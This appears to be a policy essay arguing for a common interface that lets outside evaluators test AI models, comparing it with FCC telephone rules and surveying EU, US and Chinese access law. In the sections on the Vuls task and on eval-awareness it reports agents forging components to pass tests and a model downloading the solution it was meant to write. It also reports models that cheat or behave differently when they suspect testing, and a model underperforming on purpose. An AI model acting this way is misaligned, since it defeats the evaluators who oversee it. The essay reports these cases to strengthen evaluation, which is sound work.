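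Zhang and colleagues had written that their thesis would fail if a controlled experiment on long tasks found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. On these tasks, the model did matter more. But the result may not carry over to harder tests, because when models solve over 90 per cent of the tasks, the harness can make little difference. All three harnesses also suit software work, whereas GPT-5's big drop came in a general-purpose harness.

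### Why more questions don't settle it

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings from 22 sets of agent tests would hold up under other conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In nine of the sets, rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Agreement between harnesses also varied, at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, where they use websites. The Online-Mind2Web figure is a rough estimate based on two harnesses, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

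An evaluator might hope to fix an unreliable ranking by adding more tasks. For a single set of tests, Hardy and colleagues' formula explains why this often fails:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the size of the lasting differences between models. T is how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, and H is how much it changes from harness to harness. E is the remaining random variation. The evaluator uses t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the E term but does not change H/h.

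With invented values of M = 1, T = 2, H = 1 and E = 4, reliability is 0.49 for 100 tasks in one harness. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 raises it only to 0.50, while running the original 100 tasks in each of four harnesses raises it to 0.78 and takes 400 runs per model instead of 10,000. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine sets instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

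All this counts against a standard harness more than against a standard connection. An evaluator who wants to rank models should run each of them in several harnesses, which can take thousands of runs. Dan and colleagues needed 5,778 for their nine combinations. Unless developers support a common connection, the evaluator also needs a converter for each pairing of harness and developer.

### The same software task for two developers' models

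One of the 642 tasks concerns Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses. The model has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. Suppose an evaluator gives this task to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 through a common interface.

The harness starts an isolated computer with a copy of the Vuls code, sends each model the same instruction and runs the commands it writes. When the model finishes, or after 50 minutes, the harness saves the changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the code and runs tests that the model has not seen. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a missing component forged one outside their saved changes. They would have passed if the harness had run the tests on the computer they had used.

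Dan and colleagues came close to this arrangement by running both models in mini-swe-agent. The table lists what can be compared on the Vuls task in such a setup.

| Part of the test | Same for both models | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The wording | Whether a model saw the public code and its solution in training |
| Tools | One command line | How well it suits each model |
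| Effort | A setting of "high" | How much reasoning each company gives for "high" |
| Time | 50 minutes | How fast each company's servers run |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Whether a company's filters block some security work |
| Marking | Hidden tests on a fresh copy | Nothing, if the tests are sound |

The Vuls test was flawed at first. If Vuls couldn't read an application's name, the model was instructed to use the name of its folder, which gave "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". Two setups followed the instruction and failed. After engineers added a line about removing the ".app" ending, five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. Even a perfect interface would have given every model the same faulty instruction.

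Across all 642 tasks, Gemini solved 94.9 per cent and Haiku 87.2 per cent. The time limit can't explain that gap. It cut off 78 of Gemini's runs, but 65 of them passed anyway, so unlimited time would have added at most 13 successes, or two points, to the higher score. The harness is harder to rule out. Inkling's score moved by 7.5 points between harnesses, almost as much as the 7.7-point gap between Gemini and Haiku, and Dan and colleagues didn't try those two models in a second harness. The evaluator can report that Gemini did better in this setup, but would have to run both models again in Pi and OpenCode to claim that it is the better programmer.

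Internet access also has to be the same for every system. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of its 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. A model with a search tool on its developer's servers could do the same without the harness detecting it, so a common interface would need a reliable way to switch such tools off.

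### Models that react to a test

A telephone works the same on a test bench as it does at home, but an AI model may consider whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report that followed the institute's December publication of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

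A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested won't necessarily act on it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a good deal, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

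Apollo Research found the reverse with o3, which behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. New versions of a model may also differ from old ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in a single, rather artificial environment, and calls it very tentative. A line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the same line made little difference with Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent).

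A common interface needn't make this problem worse. The model doesn't normally receive the evaluator's key or the layout of the request, because the developer's server removes them and passes on the contents. The clues are mostly in the task and in the harness's instructions, and evaluators can vary both. But the server does receive the key, so a dishonest developer could give evaluators special treatment, as Volkswagen's software did with the official emissions test. An evaluator can check for this by sending some of the same questions from an ordinary customer's account, but only once the model is on sale.

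### Who has to let whom in

The FCC's rules made the owner of the telephone network let other firms connect their devices, whereas a rule on AI evaluation would make developers open their products to outside examiners. The nearest telephone equivalent would have been a jack through which outsiders could inspect AT&T's exchanges, and the FCC never asked for one.

The reversal matters most when the host wants to refuse access. AT&T could object to a device only if it might harm the network, and a laboratory could check that with a meter. A developer mainly fears what might leave the system, through leaked methods or stolen weights, and no instrument can show in advance that an evaluator will keep a secret. A regulator would therefore find it much harder to write a short list of acceptable reasons for refusal.

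Poor compliance is also harder to spot with AI models than with telephones. A customer whose new telephone had no dial tone knew at once, and AT&T lost calls until someone fixed it. A developer could support every required field and still give evaluators a slow connection or a heavily edited version of the model's reasoning. The replies would arrive in the right format, and the developer would lose no sales.

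A common interface could still work despite this contrast. Car makers also have to give examiners access to their own products, and the diagnostic port has lasted thirty years. But the port's history suggests that evaluators would need a way to check the replies they receive, which the FCC's rules for telephones never had to provide. A common interface can remove one respectable excuse for delay, the engineering work of building separate access for each evaluator.

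### Fixing it too early or too late

Choosing its plug late had advantages for the FCC. By 1976 millions of the small jacks were already in service, which had shown that the design worked. If the FCC had required a plug in 1968, along with the Carterfone decision, it would probably have picked one of the older, bulkier kinds. The drawback was that customers spent the intervening years renting connecting arrangements.

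The electrical limits caused more trouble than the plug because the rules changed more slowly than the equipment. This affected DSL, and the FCC also had to grant waivers for equipment that used stutter dial tone, the broken tone that signals a waiting message.

In AI, the tests seem to go out of date first. SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for frontier models once they solved nearly all of it, and researchers built SWE-bench Pro to replace it. By the time Dan and colleagues had repaired SWE-bench Pro in October 2026, the best system failed only four of its 642 tasks. Harnesses don't last much longer. Zhang and colleagues cite one agent system whose designers kept the model and harness separate because assumptions built into harnesses become outdated faster than models improve. A mandate that included tests or harnesses would soon oblige evaluators to use poor tools.

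AI developers still accept the basic request format that OpenAI introduced in 2023. But a law fixing that format that year would have left no place for models' written reasoning, which evaluators now rely on.

Waiting has drawbacks too, some of them permanent. Evaluators can write a better converter later, but they can't find out which settings a server ignored during a test once the developer has retired the model. The longer they wait, the more they also depend on formats that developers designed for paying customers, who have little use for raw reasoning or the exact version of a model.

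Given these drawbacks, a common interface might best start with records of how each evaluation was run. OpenAI already asks evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the safeguards and the budget. Zhang and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their harness, but don't ask them all to use the same one. A developer's server could automatically include several of these details with each reply. If one proved useless, a later version of the specification could easily drop it.

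Developers would, however, have to build and secure new systems to answer requests for a model's activations, and a bad design would be expensive to replace. Evaluators with no white-box experience on closed models would struggle to specify a good one.

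## Who could require a common interface, and would one country's rule spread?

A government that wants a common interface needs the power to make developers give evaluators access and to specify how evaluators connect. The FCC had both powers over American telephone companies. At the end of 2026, the European Union and China can make developers open their models to officials in some circumstances, and several American bills would let the federal government do the same. No government is known to have specified a connection that every developer must offer.

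### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including all the frontier models, and applies to foreign companies that sell them in Europe. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, which supervises these models, evaluate one to check whether a company is following the Act if the documents the office has requested don't settle the matter. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

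The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most significant part of the power. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't describe the access in any detail. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, commented on draft rules meant to do so. It pointed out that outside evaluators usually get only black-box access, and cited a case in which they needed the model's internal reasoning to detect that it was deliberately underperforming.

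The European Commission's final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow much more than black-box access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may also ask for every level of access the company's own employees have, which is close to what Apollo Research wants for outside evaluators. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

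They still don't prescribe a technical form. Each decision to request access must specify the means, tools and deadline, and may set a minimum connection speed. Suppose the scientific panel warns that a new model could help people attack power grids. The AI Office might first talk to the company about its own tests. The Commission could then order the company to provide API access within two weeks to a version of the model without safeguards, with its raw reasoning included and enough capacity for 50 requests a second. A month later, it could request a quite different form of access from another company.

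The Commission may also require the company to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions from the developer but also removes the session records that developers want as a safeguard. A common interface might satisfy both sides by encrypting the log and leaving the key with a third party, who would open the log only after a suspected breach.

Finding evaluators may be harder than writing the order. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. Specialists who know how to test unreleased models have often learned by working with developers. A published interface would make it easier for the Commission to appoint someone with no such ties.

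### What signing the Code of Practice commits a developer to

Article 92 is for investigations, while routine outside testing in Europe depends more on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can't fine a company for breaking the Code itself, but a signatory that ignored it could no longer use it to show compliance and could face a fine under the Act.

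For the models with the greatest potential for harm, signatories to the Code agree to bring in independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They are exempt if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators must get appropriate access, information and time. Appropriate access means access that suits the risk being studied. The Code gives examples, such as access to the model's reasoning and to versions with fewer safeguards, but no fixed list.

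A signatory therefore can't claim that a public chatbot gives an evaluator appropriate access for every risk. But it can choose the evaluator, and it has considerable room to argue that a particular test doesn't need activations or fine-tuning. The Code doesn't cover message formats, so a developer could comply by providing access through an API, in a supervised room or on a loaned laptop.

Article 55 of the Act is a better starting point for an interface. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This duty applies to developers' own testing, and lawmakers were probably thinking of test methods. Still, a European standard for it could also cover how a harness connects to a model.

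### Washington's accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent of Article 92. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026.

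The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

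None of these commitments specifies what an auditor may examine or when the audit must end. Each company can settle both in its contract with the auditor, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who only reads documents. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair.

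Congress is considering stricter measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table also includes the three state laws on frontier developers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company and its auditor agree |
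| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company test models before use |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers assess models, which need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | Licensed verifiers see unredacted records (July version) |
| California, SB 53 | In force | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None required |
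| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Whatever an annual audit needs |

So far as published accounts show, none of the seven names an interface.

The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the companies. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. A common interface would help even evaluators who work in the developer's office. Without one, they could use the company's own tools, but they would have to learn a new set at each company, and the government would find it harder to compare results. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time to write a specification.

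The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which required verification for companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A verifier could see their unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The summary doesn't mention letting verifiers run the model. With only the access it describes, a verifier could check whether a company had followed its own test plan, but might be unable to repeat the test.

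The July version did contain a power that could lead to a common interface. It gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. If those rules required every licensed verifier to connect in the same way, a developer couldn't avoid the requirement by choosing a more lenient verifier.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures on how much of their AI development is done by AI, including work that no human reviews, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Evaluators could make these requests under the testing agreements that companies already have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models. A standard form for such figures would be much easier to agree on than access to weights.

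### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers with annual revenue over $500 million, has similar publication duties and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

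*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's choices in applying SB 53 as important for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Since the law gives nobody a right to test a model, reporting practices are the part most likely to spread. To avoid duplication, the law lets California recognise a federal rule on incident reporting as sufficient, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also meets the state's requirement. Canada's regulator did something similar in 1980 when it accepted telephones that met the FCC's requirements.

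An American developer may have to satisfy several authorities at home before it deals with any abroad, because as of December none of the three leading proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Congress had earlier seemed likely to replace the state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, and would have had CAISI write voluntary standards. The July FRONTIER Act would also have displaced the main frontier laws in all three states.

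### China's filing and testing rules

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in standardising the test itself. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has applied rules to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 filed services.

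A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explains how a company should test its own model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, which includes meeting political requirements. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of harmless ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

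Officials also test models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that they put batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give the regulator the technical help it needs. The published rules set the number of questions and the pass marks but don't specify a common interface.

China's rules would probably not push American developers towards a Chinese interface, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. The rules matter more to Chinese developers with customers abroad, who might have to answer to both the Cyberspace Administration at home and the AI Office in Europe.

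### Who could write the specification?

A regulator would probably leave the details of the interface to engineers, as California did with the diagnostic port. Several organisations could work out those details, but they have different strengths.

The Agentic AI Foundation already controls Open Responses and MCP, and its participants run the software. It can publish a new version quickly, but it has no legal authority. Most supporters of Open Responses want to sell or host models, so they have little reason to work on raw reasoning or activations. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, by contrast, test models and know what evaluators lack. So far, the network has published guidance on methods but no file format or protocol.

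CEN and CENELEC write European standards, and their joint AI committee supports the AI Act. If the Commission accepts one of their standards and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. That would give developers a strong reason to adopt an interface without making it compulsory. Internationally, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC works on AI. Both China and the United States take part, which would help a standard spread. But such committees often take about three years to finish a document, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

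CAISI is another candidate. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the June draft in Congress would have directed NIST and the Department of Energy to form coalitions with allied governments, partly to work on technical standards. Such a coalition could produce one specification for the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan, though China would then have a reason to avoid it.

### What separate systems would cost

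Suppose k authorities each want to test a developer's models. If each authority requires its own access system, and each system costs the developer F to build and secure, the total cost is k × F. With a shared system, the developer pays F once, plus an amount a for each authority's local additions, such as separate keys, storage or security checks. The total cost is F + k × a.

The shared system is cheaper when

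k > F ÷ (F − a)

provided a is smaller than F. In these invented figures, a separate system costs $4 million. The local additions cost $0.5 million per authority when requirements are similar and $3.5 million when they differ a great deal.

| Authorities (invented figures) | Separate systems | Shared, similar requirements | Shared, very different requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
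| 2 | $8 million | $5 million | $11 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $6.5 million | $21.5 million |
| 10 | $40 million | $9 million | $39 million |

When requirements are similar, sharing saves money as soon as a second authority joins. When they differ greatly, sharing breaks even with eight authorities and saves money only with nine or more. The size of the local additions therefore matters as much as the number of authorities. A regulator that accepts the common messages but insists on its own encryption, data centre and log format may remove most of the savings.

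The formula also gives the first authority an advantage. Once a developer has built a system for the EU, serving a second authority costs another $0.5 million if that authority accepts the same system, and $4 million if it requires a different one. The developer will therefore offer the European system to everyone else, which is the mechanism behind the Brussels effect on a small scale.

The saving may be too small to matter much to the largest companies. If ten authorities had similar requirements, the developer would save $31 million. The July FRONTIER Act's verification duty applied to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and $31 million is about 0.3 per cent of that. Such companies may care more about their security engineers' time.

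Authorities could gain more than developers from a common interface. With ten authorities and six developers, it would replace 60 separate connections with 16, one for each party. A large government could pay for its own connection to each of the six developers, but a small country might be unable to test frontier models without using someone else's connections.

The formula leaves out the effort of reaching agreement and the risk of a shared flaw. A flaw in a shared design could expose every developer that uses it, whereas a thief who breaks into one of ten separate systems gets no help with the others. Authorities therefore have a good reason to keep keys and servers separate even if the messages are the same.

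### Pressures towards one interface, and against it

The few frontier developers offer much the same API in every country where they sell. If six companies agreed on a common interface, it could cover most of the American market. Government institutes in several countries can share Inspect, so an adapter that one writes is useful to the rest. Private auditors would also have reason to want a common interface, since a firm with clients in California and London could train its staff once.

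Governments' need for secrecy makes a common interface less likely. An institute that tests whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't want its questions to pass through the developer's ordinary servers. In 2024 Anthropic let the US nuclear weapons agency test a Claude model in a top-secret environment. A foreign evaluator couldn't use that connection, and the agency would be unlikely to publish its details.

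Rivalry between countries could cut off access altogether. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts how the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the order. If a similar order made no exception for foreign governments, the European Commission could demand access that American law forbade Anthropic to give, and a common protocol would not resolve that conflict.

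Distrust of foreign evaluators may be the most persistent difficulty. An American company that accepts federal staff in its offices under the SAFE AI Act might not admit officials from twenty other governments. The US government might not allow this either, because they could take home details of a technology that the United States treats as strategic.

Legal duties differ too, even within one country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft in Congress defined catastrophic risk more broadly than the state laws. California and New York counted deaths, injuries or damage only if they came from a single incident, while the draft had no such requirement. The differences between China and the EU are much larger, because Chinese officials check political content that European officials have no duty to control.

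But most of these conflicts concern who may connect, what they may see and which questions they ask. They give governments little reason to want different names for the field that holds the model's reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, accepts requests in OpenAI's format despite the rivalry between China and the United States, because customers already have software that uses it. Governments could use the same message format while each kept its own rules on access, much as telephone makers fitted the same modular socket to telephones for countries with different wall plugs.

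The exceptions are at the more sensitive levels of access. A connection to a model's activations or weights needs security features that depend on whom the developer is trying to keep out. Countries that see each other as possible thieves are unlikely to design those features together or trust each other's designs.

### Models that anyone can download

Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. In 2025 CAISI tested several of DeepSeek's open-weight models without needing DeepSeek to grant access.

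An evaluator with a model's weights can read the raw reasoning, calculate token probabilities, record activations and fine-tune a copy. The developer can't see the questions, slow the connection or switch models during the test. vLLM and other free programs for running open-weight models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an evaluator can use the same harness as for a closed model.

Evaluators still need the developer's cooperation to examine the training data, which the published weights don't include, and any unreleased filters that protect the developer's own hosted service. They also need it to test a model before publication. Early testing is especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, whereas a company that sells a closed model can withdraw it or add safeguards if a test goes badly.

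The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Western evaluators can examine China's leading public models more deeply than some American ones. That weakens the objection that a common interface would be pointless without China. An American or European interface could be useful for closed Western models even if no Chinese developer adopted it.

### An order, a contract or an agreement

The Commission could act alone by attaching the same technical annex to every Article 92 decision. The annex would specify the request format, the details each reply must include and how to switch off logging. Developers would soon prepare for it. No new law would be necessary, and the threat of a fine would give developers a reason to build the connection properly.

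Article 92 is limited to particular investigations. If the Commission uses it once or twice a year, a developer may prefer to build something temporary each time. The annex would also bind only the companies under investigation, and they could offer the interface to European officials alone. If Congress passed one of the three bills, the American regulator it created could issue a broader order, since it would deal with every major American developer before release.

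A large buyer could instead make the interface a condition of sale. In 2025 the US government arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar or less. The companies plainly did not make these deals for the revenue, and would probably accept some technical conditions to have civil servants use their products. A government could require any supplier to let approved evaluators connect through a published interface. It could introduce the condition in a few months and change it when the next contract came up.

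Audits could have the same effect. Shops that accept payment cards follow a common security standard because the card companies require it through contracts with banks, and this works across borders without a treaty. AI has no equivalent of Visa or Mastercard that every developer must deal with. An auditor who insists on a common interface may lose the client to one who doesn't. Licensing would solve this if every licensed auditor had to require the same interface. Insurers could also help if several refused to cover developers whose models independent evaluators couldn't test.

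The remaining possibility is for developers and evaluators to agree on a specification and for lawmakers to cite it later. The car port got its detailed rules in roughly this way, and New Zealand turned an industry standard for bank data into a legal one. Agreeing on the specification first lets engineers find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Developers could begin with the details that their servers can already report about each test run.

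Developers writing a specification by themselves could also leave out whatever they would rather not provide. They might omit raw reasoning, for example, and a legislature that cited the specification would make that omission official. Evaluators therefore need votes in the group that writes it, as well as a chance to comment. The agreement might also seem to work well enough that it never becomes law. Europe's voluntary agreement on micro-USB chargers let Apple keep its own socket for more than a decade.

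If lawmakers cite a particular edition of a specification, the requirement stays fixed until they amend it, but if they cite the latest edition, the body that writes the specification can change the law without asking them. Canada accepted that risk when it adopted the FCC's "current" requirements, but the FCC was a public agency. For an AI specification, a regulator could approve each new edition within, say, 60 days and let the old one remain valid for a year while developers and evaluators update their software.
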